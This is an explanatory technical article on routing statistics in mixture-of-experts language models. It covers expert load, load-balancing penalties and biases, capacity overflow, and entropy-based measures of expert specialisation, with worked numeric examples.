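# Routing Statistics in Mixture-of-Experts Models: What Expert Load and Specialisation Reveal

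## How a mixture-of-experts model chooses its experts, and why the choice is inspected

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of its input. This design has become dominant for large language models because it lets developers add parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) without a matching rise in the computation needed for each word. A small component called the router picks the experts separately for every word at every layer. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can log these picks. Routing statistics are the counts and averages that researchers compute from such a log. They measure how often each expert runs, how evenly the work is spread, and which kinds of text go to which experts.

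### Tokens, layers and the feed-forward block

A language model reads text as tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. It represents each token as a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, which it updates through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard architecture, each layer has two parts. Attention adds information from other tokens to a token's hidden state. The feed-forward network, or feed-forward block, then transforms each token's vector separately. As *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* (Deng, 2026) explains, the vector already carries the relevant context by then, so "apple" in a recipe and "apple" in a program can reach the feed-forward block as quite different vectors.

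Each part of a layer computes an update and adds it to the hidden state. The final vector, from which the model predicts the next token, is therefore a sum of contributions from every component. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) relies on this additive structure to trace a prediction back to individual experts.

In a dense model, every token goes through the whole feed-forward network of each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this network with a router and several feed-forward networks, called experts, that have different learned weights. Only the feed-forward network is duplicated. Mixtral 8x7B, a well-known early example with open weights, has eight experts per layer but only one set of attention weights, so it has about 47 billion parameters rather than the 56 billion its name suggests. Each layer also has its own experts, so expert 7 in one layer is unrelated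 to expert 7 in the next.

### The routing step

The router in most current models is a single matrix W with one row per expert. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, write out the standard form. The router multiplies the hidden state x by W to get one score per expert (some models add a learned constant to each score):

s = Wx

The layer then keeps the k experts with the highest scores, a rule known as top-k routing. Call this set S. A softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to one, gives each selected expert its routing weight:

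gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), summing over the experts j in S

Finally each selected expert Eᵢ processes x, and the layer adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summing over the experts i in S

For example, suppose a layer has four experts and k = 2. Let the hidden state be x = (1, 2), and let the four rows of W be (0, 1), (−0.5, 0.7), (1, 0) and (1, −1). The scores are 2, 0.9, 1 and −1, so the layer selects experts 1 and 3 and does not run experts 2 and 4. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, the routing weights of the selected experts are 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 1 returns (1, 0) and expert 3 returns (0, 2), the layer's output is 0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2), or about (0.73, 0.54).

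A small change in the hidden state can change which experts are selected. If x moves slightly, to (0.9, 2), the scores of experts 2 and 3 become 0.95 and 0.9, and expert 2 takes second place. A log of only the selected experts' names shows a different route, even though x has barely moved and the two scores were close both before and after. Logging the scores as well shows how narrow the margin was.

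Models compute the weights differently, which affects what an average routing weight means. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models apply the softmax only to the selected experts, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In other descriptions, the model applies the softmax to all the experts and then selects. The two weights in the toy case would then be 0.57 and 0.21, which no longer add up to one. Some models use a sigmoid function instead of the softmax. All three methods select the same experts, but a weight of 0.2 under one method is not the same quantity as a weight of 0.2 under another.

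The training loss (a measure of how badly the model predicted the next token) depends only on the experts that ran. In the toy case, it carries no information about what expert 2 would have contributed, and Yoon and colleagues show that the gradient that would adjust expert 2's score is exactly zero for that token. A trained router's preference for expert 3 therefore does not show that the two experts were ever compared on tokens like this one.

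### Shared experts and the size of current models

Many models add shared experts, which run on every token without being selected by the router. The Korean model Solar Open has one alongside 128 routed experts, according to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). Mellum 2's developers tried one and dropped it because the extra computation slowed inference with no measurable gain in quality at their scale, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). A Chinese-language survey, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), lists the shared path as an optional part of the common design. The router's choices don't include shared experts, so a routing log can omit a considerable part of the computation. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, selects six experts per token and has two shared ones, so a log of its router covers six of the eight networks that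 process each token in a layer.

The number of experts has grown quickly. Mixtral selects 2 of 8 experts per token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, selects 16 of 896 routed experts per token, according to the technical report *Kimi K3* (2026). The Kimi K3 model card also lists two shared experts and 93 layers, one of them dense. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 128 experts with 8 active for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table lists these models alongside the other open models that researchers often study.

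| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Parameters, total / active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 0 | 7B / 1.3B |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 64 | 6 | 2 | 16B / 2.4B |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | 0 | 20.9B / 3.6B |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 0 | 30.5B / 3.3B |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 128 | 4 | 0 | 116.8B / 5.1B |
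| Kimi K3 | 93 | 896 | 16 | 2 | 2.8T / 104B |

For each token, Qwen3-30B-A3B selects eight experts in each of its 48 layers, or 384 in total. Each layer has about 1.4 trillion possible sets of eight experts, which is one reason researchers usually count how often each expert runs and seldom how often each combination does. Much of the published analysis comes from the smaller models in the table. Findings from layers with 32 to 128 experts may not carry over to layers with 896, and there is little evidence either way so far.

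### Why developers inspect routing

During training, developers look for experts that receive too few or too many tokens. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) notes that, without correction, a model tends to rely on a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. The zero gradient described above helps to explain why this imbalance reinforces itself. An expert that receives no tokens learns nothing from the prediction loss, so it doesn't improve in ways that would make the router more likely to pick it. Developers counter this with load-balancing rules, which push the router towards equal use of the experts.

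Uneven use also wastes hardware. Large models spread their experts over many processors, and the *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) lists both collapse and lower computational efficiency as consequences of imbalance in this arrangement. Kimi (2026) built a fully balanced training method to keep imbalance from slowing the system at the scale of Kimi K3.

An even load is not enough, because experts can share the work equally and still all learn the same thing. Redundant experts take up memory without adding capacity. According to *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026), this is the failure developers mainly want to catch when they monitor specialisation, the degree to which experts differ in what they take in or put out. In that paper's account, the developers' interest is practical, and a report that experts look specialised is not necessarily a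 claim that anyone understands them.

After training, engineers use the log to help decide which experts to remove and where to place the rest. The feed-forward part holds 114.7 billion of the 116.8 billion parameters in gpt-oss-120b, so anyone who wants a smaller model will look there first. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) describes the now-standard procedure for pruning, the removal of parts of a trained model. Engineers rank the experts by some observed quantity, such as how often each one runs or its average routing weight, delete the lowest-ranked, and train the remaining model a little further to recover lost ability. Knowing which experts are busy also helps with placement, because the processor has to read the selected experts' weights from memory and token vectors may have to travel between processors. The survey of architectures lists the placement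 of experts while the model is running as a usual part of a 2026 design.

### Why routing attracts interpreters

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained networks to learn which part of a model does what. In a dense model, the neuron, a single number inside the feed-forward network, is the obvious unit to study but a poor one, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

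A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a few active features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Herbst and colleagues consider it a drawback that training one for every layer takes large amounts of data and computation.

Recording a router's choices takes almost no extra computation, because the model must make a discrete choice of experts for every token in order to run. The record is also small enough to store. For gpt-oss-20b, it consists of 24 lists of four expert numbers per token. With 32 experts and hidden states of 2,880 numbers, each router matrix in that model has about 92,000 entries, a tiny share of the model's 20.9 billion parameters. A dense model has no equivalent record, since every token passes through every feed-forward network and the analyst must decide afterwards which neurons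 counted as active. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) accept that redundant experts and variable routing make these models harder to interpret in some respects, but they argue that discrete activation makes it easier to find the components responsible for a result. They also found, without needing to train a probe, that Phi-3.5-MoE uses the same few experts in its first layer for all the languages they tried. They could not explain this, but suspected poor load balancing.

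The log can also interest attackers. Wang and colleagues point to security research that treats expert usage as a side channel, an indirect leak of information, because which experts the model uses depends on its hidden states, and those depend on what the user typed.

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablation, which means removing the component's output and measuring what changes. Engmann and colleagues set one expert's output to zero at one token and record how much worse the model predicts the next token. Removing expert 3 in the toy case would change the layer's output from (0.73, 0.54) to (0.73, 0). Whether the prediction gets worse depends on how the later layers use the second number, and the routing log does not record this.

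Routing records show which experts ran, but researchers disagree about what can be inferred from this about the computation. Selection alone is weak evidence, since a selected expert can return a vector close to zero, as Herbst and colleagues point out. One view is that experts divide the work by subject and language, which fits Bandarkar and colleagues' findings of experts that run far more often for one language or for mathematics. Herbst and colleagues hold instead that experts perform narrow operations on words and syntax, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Lasy and colleagues think each expert serves many unrelated features, so no single description of it can be right. Wang and colleagues argue that routing merely reflects the geometry of the hidden states, with similar vectors going to similar experts. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) makes a related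 claim, that a common core of experts ranks among the most used in nearly every subject.

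## Expert load, load balancing and capacity overflow

Expert load, the share of a layer's token assignments that one expert receives, is the simplest statistic in a routing record. Developers typically train mixture-of-experts models under a load-balancing rule, so the loads in a finished model reflect that rule as well as the text being processed.

In an example layer with four experts, the router selects one expert per token (k = 1). In a batch of eight tokens, experts 1 to 4 receive 4, 2, 1 and 1 tokens, so their loads are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. Equal loads would be 25%, or two tokens, per expert.

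### Routing collapse

An unbalanced model's tendency to rely on a few experts is usually called routing collapse. It can start by chance, when the router's arbitrary initial weights send a few more tokens to one expert, which then improves faster. As that expert's output becomes more useful for the prediction, training raises the router's scores for it, and it receives even more tokens.

In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) called this imbalance self-reinforcing and measured its effect on perplexity, a measure of prediction error. They trained language models with 256 experts, four of them selected per token, under different balancing settings. With no balancing, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the mean load, so it processed more than a quarter of all tokens. That model's perplexity was 39.8, compared with 35.6 or 35.7 for every balanced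 version. A balanced model with only 32 experts scored 39.7 on the same benchmark, so the imbalance eliminated the whole gain from having 256 experts instead of 32.

### Measures of imbalance

The most common measure in current work is maximum violation, which Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced at the Chinese developer DeepSeek:

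maximum violation = (largest load ÷ mean load) − 1

In the example, the busiest expert has four tokens against a mean of two, so the maximum violation is 1. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the loads divided by their mean, takes all the experts into account. Researchers often square it. The example's loads deviate from the mean by 2, 0, −1 and −1, so the mean squared deviation is 1.5. Dividing this by the squared mean of 4 gives a squared coefficient of variation of 0.375.

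*MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called expert utilisation, which is the sum of the experts' loads with each load capped at an equal share. The example scores 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.75.

An expert is dead if it receives no tokens for many consecutive training steps. Kempner Institute's *Aux loss and balancing*, a page of software documentation, gives rules of thumb for judging expert token counts. Experts within about 20% of the mean are balanced, and an expert with at least twice the mean is "hot", which may or may not be a problem. Expert 1 in the example would barely qualify as hot.

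| Tokens per expert | Maximum violation | Squared coefficient of variation | Expert utilisation | Idle experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 3 |

Maximum violation depends only on the busiest expert, so it can be the same whether or not some experts are dead. For example, it is 1 for expert loads of 4, 2, 1, 1 and also for loads of 4, 4, 0, 0, where half the experts are idle.

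The scale of the maximum violation also depends on the model. Its worst possible value is N/k − 1, where N is the number of routed experts. That is 3 for Mixtral and 55 for Kimi K3. The measured value also depends on sample size. A router that picked experts uniformly at random would still give some expert four or more of the eight tokens about 45% of the time, but over a million tokens its maximum violation would be well under 0.01.

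Published figures are also hard to compare because papers calculate maximum violation differently. Wang, Gao and colleagues average it over a model's layers. Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*, report its value in the worst layer. *Function Over Form* (2026) applies the formula to the tokens each processor handles, which may be spread across several experts.

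### Balancing through the training loss

Shazeer and colleagues added two penalties to the training loss. They define the importance of an expert as the sum of the routing weights it receives over a batch. The importance loss is then

L_importance = w × CV(importance)²

where CV is the coefficient of variation over the experts and w is a strength that the developer sets by hand. Equal importance does not guarantee equal load. An expert with one token at weight 0.9 has the same importance as an expert with nine tokens at weight 0.1, although it does a ninth of the work. They therefore added a load loss of the same form:

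L_load = w × CV(load)²

An expert's token count is hard to train on because it changes only in whole numbers. A small change in the router's weights usually leaves the count the same, so the gradient is zero. Shazeer and colleagues avoided this problem by adding random noise to the router's scores. For each token and expert, they calculated the probability that the expert would make the top k if its noise were drawn again. Summing an expert's probabilities over the batch gives a smooth estimate of its load, which gradients can change. In their tests, the busiest expert carried 1.47 times the mean load with the importance loss alone and 1.15 times with the load loss alone.

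Google's later models used a simpler rule. Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *GShard*, a 600-billion-parameter translation system, started from the idea of minimising the mean square of the experts' shares. Since the shares come from counts, they replaced one of the two factors in each square with the router's average probability for that expert, which does have a gradient. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, gave the rule its best-known form:

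loss = α × N × Σ fᵢPᵢ, summing over the N experts

Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the mean probability that the router gives expert i over the batch, and α is a small coefficient. Suppose the mean probabilities in the example are 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15. The sum is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.125 × 0.15 + 0.125 × 0.15 = 0.3125. Multiplying by the number of experts, four, gives 1.25, compared with 1 when tokens and probabilities are spread evenly. The gradient with respect to each Pᵢ is proportional to fᵢ, so it pushes expert 1's probability down four times as hard as expert 3's. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which makes the penalty in the example 0.0125.

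Loads can be unequal even when the logged value is 1. If the router's mean probability were 0.25 for every expert, the formula would give exactly 1 for any token counts, including 4, 2, 1 and 1. This can happen when the router sends many tokens to expert 1 but gives it only a slightly higher probability than the other experts for those tokens.

The penalty can also worsen the model's predictions. Wang, Gao and colleagues found that a large α did so noticeably, while a small one let the router collapse. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) likewise warns that the balancing gradient can conflict with specialisation. But when Shazeer and colleagues varied the strengths of their two penalties together from 0.01 to 1, perplexity barely changed.

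### Balancing through a bias

Wang, Gao and colleagues proposed a method, loss-free balancing, that adjusts the selection directly and adds nothing to the training loss. Each expert has a bias, which starts at zero. Training then repeats four steps for every batch:

1. The layer adds each expert's bias to its score and selects the k experts with the highest sums.
2. It computes the routing weights from the original scores, without the biases.
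3. After the batch, the training program compares each expert's token count with the mean.
4. It lowers the bias of every expert above the mean by a fixed step u, and raises the bias of every expert below the mean by u.

With u = 0.001, the example's batch lowers expert 1's bias by 0.001, leaves expert 2's unchanged and raises the other two by 0.001. If the same imbalance lasted for 100 batches, expert 1's bias would be −0.1 and expert 3's would be 0.1. A token with a score of 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.45 for expert 3 would then go to expert 3, because the scores with bias added would be 0.50 and 0.55. The weight on expert 3's output would still come from the original score of 0.45.

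A step size u of 0.0001 balanced the loads too slowly early in training, and one of 0.01 made them fluctuate later.

The program uses counts from past batches because a bias based on the current text would leak information about later tokens, and a language model must predict each token without that information. Expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks a fixed number of tokens so that loads are equal, has the same problem. Wang, Gao and colleagues calculated that it could leak more than 50 bits per token in a nine-layer model with 16 experts and an average of two experts per token, enough to identify the next token.

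In models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the bias method cut maximum violation from 0.72 and 0.52, respectively, to 0.04, and predictions improved slightly. The bias itself may explain little of the improvement in predictions, because the penalty it was compared with balanced load within each sequence, while the bias balances it across whole batches. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) tests the two factors separately. In 1-billion-parameter models, validation loss was 2.258 with a penalty per sequence and 2.253 with either the bias or a penalty per batch. Falke and colleagues compared four balancing methods in 98 configurations of a small model and concluded that the set of tokens over which a method balances matters more than the choice of method.

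### What current large models do

DeepSeek-V3, which has 256 routed experts per layer and selects eight, relies mainly on the bias. Its developers used u = 0.001 for the first 14.3 trillion training tokens and then froze the biases for the last 500 billion. They also kept a Switch-type penalty within each sequence, with a coefficient of only 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance. As *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* points out, it is therefore inaccurate to say DeepSeek-V3 has no balance loss.

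Kimi K3 also uses a bias, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, but calculates it differently. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that the fixed step becomes hard to tune with 896 experts per layer. The developers replaced it with quantile balancing, which sets each bias directly. For every token, the program finds the score an expert must beat to enter the top k. Subtracting the expert's own score gives the bias it would have needed for that token. In the eight-token example, an expert's fair share is two tokens, so the program sorts the eight required biases and sets the new bias at about the second smallest. All the biases change at once, so the next batch is only approximately balanced.

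During training, the tokens are spread over many processors, so no single processor holds all the required biases. According to Neitemeier and colleagues, Kimi K3's developers estimate the right value by pooling coarse counts from every processor. Other teams calculate a value on each processor and average the results, which is not equivalent. In a 7.5-billion-parameter test model, replacing the averages with the exact value reduced maximum violation over the whole batch from 0.92 to 0.74.

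The biases stay in the finished model and can strongly affect which experts are selected. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the weights of several open models and found that in some layers of Kimi K3, the bias displaces the router's top-scoring expert for more than 70% of tokens. It occasionally promotes an expert that ranks below 400th by router score. The experts selected in such a layer are therefore poor evidence of which experts the router scored highest.

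### Capacity and overflow

None of these penalties or biases guarantees equal loads in a particular batch. GShard and Switch Transformers therefore also set a hard limit on the number of tokens an expert could accept. Fedus and colleagues explain that their hardware needed to know the size of every array in advance, although routing decisions only became known while the model ran. The limit is the expert's capacity:

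capacity = capacity factor × tokens × k / N

At a capacity factor of 1, each expert in the example has room for 1 × 8 × 1 / 4 = 2 tokens. Expert 1 can take only two of its four tokens, so the other two overflow. Experts 3 and 4 each have an empty slot, which still uses computation and memory. At a factor of 1.5, one token overflows and five of the 12 slots are empty. At a factor of 2, no tokens overflow, but eight of the 16 slots are empty. Ignoring rounding, tokens overflow whenever maximum violation exceeds the capacity factor minus 1.

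In Switch Transformers, a token that overflows in a layer is not processed by any expert there, and the residual connection carries its hidden state unchanged to the next layer. GShard selects up to two experts per token, and a token counts as overflowed only if both are full.

GShard fills the places in order, so a token's position in the batch can determine whether an expert processes it. If expert 1's tokens in the example were numbers 1, 3, 4 and 7, the last two would overflow, though they might have fitted in a batch with different tokens. GShard also divides each batch into groups with separate allowances, so a token can overflow in one group while the same expert has room in another. For models like these, a log of the router's choices for a token may include experts that never processed it.

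Tokens that overflow an expert's capacity miss its computation, but raising capacity to prevent this wastes computation on unused slots. Fedus and colleagues found the overflow tolerable when load was well balanced, with typically under 1% of tokens dropped. Lowering the capacity factor from 2 to 1 raised training speed from 860 to 1,000 examples a second, while log perplexity after 100,000 steps rose only from 1.554 to 1.561.

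### Imbalance as delay

Software has since removed the need for this choice. *MegaBlocks* (Gale, Narayanan and colleagues, 2022) rewrote the computation so that each expert could process a variable number of tokens, with none dropped. The system trained models up to 40% faster than the leading alternative of the time. NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts package*, part of a widely used training library, now drops no tokens by default but offers a capacity factor as an option. DeepSeek-V3 drops no tokens during training or inference.

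Without overflow, imbalance slows the model down. The processors that hold the experts exchange tokens at every layer. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026), which covers serving software for DeepSeek's models, explains that the whole group must wait for the busiest processors. If each expert in the example had its own processor and time were proportional to tokens, the layer would take as long as the busiest processor needs for its four tokens, which is twice as long as with equal loads.

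Where experts are placed changes this figure even when routing stays the same. On two processors, putting experts 1 and 2 together gives processor loads of 6 and 2, a maximum violation of 0.5. Putting experts 1 and 3 together gives 5 and 3, or 0.25. Engineers can also copy a busy expert. With a second copy of expert 1 on a fifth processor, each copy handles two tokens and no processor exceeds two. DeepSeek-V3's developers use 32 such copies when the model reads prompts, and they use load statistics that they update about every ten minutes to choose which experts to copy. Open Source For You reports that MoonEP, the communication library that Moonshot AI released with Kimi K3, uses the router's current output to plan its copies and gives every processor a predictable workload however uneven the routing is.

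Processor loads can therefore be equal while expert loads are not, so a report of good balance may refer only to the processors. Token counts are also an imperfect guide to delay. When DeepSeek-V3 generates text, each expert usually handles at most 256 tokens at a time, and reading the expert's weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic.

### Balance on average and within a document

Suppose the eight tokens in the example come from one document, and a second document of eight tokens sends 0, 2, 3 and 3 tokens to the four experts. Across both documents, every expert receives four tokens and maximum violation is 0. But maximum violation is 1 within the first document and 0.5 within the second, where expert 1 receives no tokens. An average over a large collection of text can therefore look balanced however uneven the individual documents are, as long as different documents overload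 different experts.

In Neitemeier and colleagues' test model, which selects six of 256 experts, maximum violation was 0.74 over all the tokens in a training step but 5.38 over the smaller batches that a group of processors handles together. The busiest expert in a small batch received more than six times the mean load. A single bias per expert cannot fix this, because it is the same for every small batch. The team added a correction to the router's gradients based on the local loads. In a longer run of 500 billion tokens, the correction lowered maximum violation in the small batches from 5.14 to 4.15 but raised it over the whole training step from 0.44 to 0.63. The team trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

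Local imbalance can be harmless or even useful. *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* reports significantly uneven routing even in well-trained models, and argues that this is natural if some experts hold the knowledge of a particular domain. Forcing every document to use all experts equally would work against that, but developers can do it by accident. *Demons in the Detail* explains that common training software calculates the balancing penalty over the few sequences on one processor and then averages the results, so the penalty acts almost on single sequences. Developers who thought they were balancing over a large batch may have been pushing the router to spread each text evenly across experts. Any reported load figure needs to state which tokens it covers, because load can be balanced across a batch but uneven within each document.

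### Equal load without useful experts

A router that assigned tokens at random would spread the load perfectly evenly over a large sample, but its choices would carry no information about the text. Hash routing comes close to this, assigning each token by a fixed calculation on its number in the vocabulary, without learning. According to the chip maker Cerebras, hash routing keeps the load equal in every layer, but the experts learn overlapping representations and it does not work very well.

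Learned routers can fail in a similar way. Li, Jin and colleagues argue that maximum violation, the coefficient of variation and the share of dropped tokens all test whether some experts get too much work, so these metrics miss redundant experts with equal loads. In their experiments with 512-expert models, such experts were more common in early layers. They propose applying the maximum-violation formula to the sum of the routing weights each expert receives, which is in effect what Shazeer and colleagues call importance. If two experts each process 100 tokens, one at an average weight of 0.4 and the other at 0.05, their loads are equal but their summed weights differ by a factor of eight.

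Routing weights don't measure the size of the vector that an expert returns. In models that Jin and colleagues trained with 768 experts per layer, the weights inside the lower layers' experts shrank to less than a tenth of their initial size, while training loss and load measures looked normal throughout. When they switched off all the routed experts in a collapsed layer, the model's quality hardly changed. They also found collapsed layers in three released models, MiMo-v2.5-pro, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max.

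## Routing entropy and measures of specialisation

Entropy measures how evenly a quantity is spread. It helps distinguish a balanced router that sorts tokens by content from one that assigns them at random. Researchers use "routing entropy" for two different measures. Per-token entropy describes how evenly the router spreads probability over the experts for a single token. Load entropy describes how evenly the router distributes many tokens among the experts in a layer.

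### Per-token entropy and load entropy

Let pᵢ(x) be the probability that the router gives expert i for token x, from a softmax over all N experts. The per-token entropy is

H(x) = −Σ pᵢ(x) log₂ pᵢ(x), summing over the N experts

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. It is 0 if the router puts all its probability on one expert, and log₂ N if it gives every expert the same probability. The example token in the first section had scores of 2, 0.9, 1 and −1 for its four experts, which give probabilities of 0.57, 0.19, 0.21 and 0.03. Its entropy is therefore 1.54 bits out of a possible 2.

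Some researchers compute the entropy from only the routing weights of the selected experts. For the same token these are 0.73 and 0.27, which gives 0.84 bits. Su and Liu (2026), in *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE*, prove that this entropy never exceeds the entropy over all experts and never exceeds log₂ k. In a model that selects one expert per token it is always 0, even if the router scored a second expert almost as high.

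For load entropy, let p̄ᵢ be the average of pᵢ(x) over all the tokens in the sample:

H(load) = −Σ p̄ᵢ log₂ p̄ᵢ, summing over the N experts

Many papers calculate entropy from the counted loads instead of the average probabilities. The loads of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% in the previous section have an entropy of 1.75 bits.

Dividing either entropy by log₂ N scales it to between 0 and 1, so that layers with different numbers of experts can be compared. The example token's 1.54 bits become 0.77, and the loads' 1.75 bits become 0.875. The right divisor is less obvious for the entropy over selected experts. The token's 0.84 bits become 0.84 when divided by log₂ k and 0.42 when divided by log₂ N.

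### The difference is mutual information

Mutual information measures how much the identity of the token reveals about the choice of expert. It is the average, over tokens, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the router's probabilities for that token and its average probabilities:

I = average over tokens of Σ pᵢ(x) log₂ (pᵢ(x) / p̄ᵢ)

The logarithm of the ratio splits into two parts. The part with log₂ pᵢ(x) averages to minus the mean per-token entropy. In the other part, log₂ p̄ᵢ is the same for every token, so averaging replaces pᵢ(x) with p̄ᵢ and leaves the load entropy. Therefore

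I = load entropy − mean per-token entropy

Three routers with four experts each show why we need both the entropy of each token's routing probabilities and the entropy of those probabilities averaged over all tokens. The first router gives every token equal probabilities. The second is certain about every token and sends a quarter of the tokens to each expert. The third is also certain, but always picks the same expert. The per-token entropy is zero for both the second and third routers, so it can't distinguish them, and the entropy of the average is equally high for the first and second.

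| Router | Mean per-token entropy | Load entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities for every token | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Certain and balanced | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Always the same expert | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The first two routers have the same load entropy, and the last two have the same per-token entropy. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) describes the first router's behaviour as the least specialised form of balanced routing, because its choices are independent of the token.

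The subtraction works only if both entropies come from the same probabilities. Suppose a router gives four experts nearly equal probabilities for every token but sends tokens to them in the proportions 4, 2, 1 and 1. The counted loads have an entropy of 1.75 bits, and the mean per-token entropy is almost 2 bits. The difference is about −0.25 bits, but mutual information cannot be negative.

High mutual information is not evidence of useful specialisation. Hash routing, for example, reaches the maximum of log₂ N bits if it selects one expert per token and loads all N experts equally, even though its experts overlap. Selecting only a few experts can also guarantee a high value. Su and Liu show that if a router selects k experts per token and every expert in the layer has the same average routing weight, the mutual information based on those weights is at least log₂(N/k). For Qwen3-30B-A3B,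 which selects 8 of 128 experts, that minimum is 4 bits out of a possible 7, whatever the router has learned.

### Other uses of the same names

The "normalized routing entropy" that Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026) report in *MoRE* is the normalised load entropy, computed from each expert's share of tokens. A value near 1 means that the load is balanced across experts. Some researchers use the normalised entropy of each token's routing probabilities as a sign of the router's uncertainty, and a value near 1 on that measure would mean that the router hardly prefers any expert.

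*A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi, 2026) computes a load entropy separately for each category of word. A category's load entropy can be high because the router spreads its probability across many experts for each word, or because it concentrates its probability on a few experts for each word but favours different experts for different words. Per-token entropies are needed to tell these cases apart.

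*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) also measures the entropy of the whole set of k selected experts. This is hard to estimate because there are so many possible sets. A layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 1.4 trillion, which allows an entropy of up to about 40 bits. A sample of a million tokens contains at most a million different sets, so the estimate cannot exceed about 20 bits. The paper also estimates the mutual information between layers' selections and uses those figures mainly for qualitative comparison.

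### Two shares that are easy to confuse

Falke and colleagues note that no measure of specialisation has gained wide acceptance. *OLMoE* (2024), the paper that introduced the open model of that name, uses the share of a domain's tokens that go to an expert:

domain specialisation = (tokens from domain D that select expert i) / (all tokens from domain D)

If the router picked k of N experts at random, this share would be k/N, or 12.5% for OLMoE and 25% for Mixtral. The average over a layer's experts is always k/N, because every token selects exactly k of them, so only the differences between experts are informative. An expert with a high overall load can exceed k/N in every domain without being specialised, so when loads are uneven, its share of all tokens is a better baseline than k/N. For papers that count assignments instead of tokens, the chance rate is 1/N, because each token accounts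 for k assignments.

The reverse share is the proportion of an expert's tokens that come from the domain. It can differ greatly from the first share, which is the proportion of the domain's tokens that go to the expert. Suppose 10% of a corpus is code, and the router sends an expert 30% of the code tokens and 10% of the others. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, the expert receives 300 of the 1,000 code tokens and 900 of the 9,000 others. A chart of the first share would make it look like a code expert, although only 300 of its 1,200 tokens, or 25%, are code.

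The reverse share also depends on the composition of the corpus. If half the corpus were code and the router behaved the same way, the expert would receive 1,500 code tokens and 500 others, so 75% of its input would be code. The ratio of 30% to 10% is 3 in both cases, so it is safer to compare between corpora.

Falke and colleagues avoid this problem by making their domains the same size. They train small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, each one eighth of the data. Their measure, routing purity, takes each expert's most common language, calculates the share of the expert's tokens that are in that language, and averages over the experts:

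routing purity = (1/N) Σ (largest share of expert i's tokens from one domain), summing over the N experts

An expert that ignored language would score about 12.5%. The team leaves out digits, punctuation and other tokens that a classifier cannot confidently assign to a language. Some evidence supports leaving them out. The model predicted worse when the team forced the router to send every token to experts reserved for its language than when they did so for only about half the tokens.

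The same two shares can be calculated for single words. *OLMoE* defines vocabulary specialisation as the proportion of a token's occurrences that go to a given expert. The token can be either the one the model is reading or the one that comes next. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) instead calculates the entropy of the words each expert receives. Low entropy means the expert receives a narrow vocabulary.

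### Divergence from an average

Herbst and colleagues compare an expert's whole mix of inputs with its layer's. They sort the vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens and let P be the proportions in which an expert receives the clusters. Q is the average of these proportions over all the experts in the layer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

S = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

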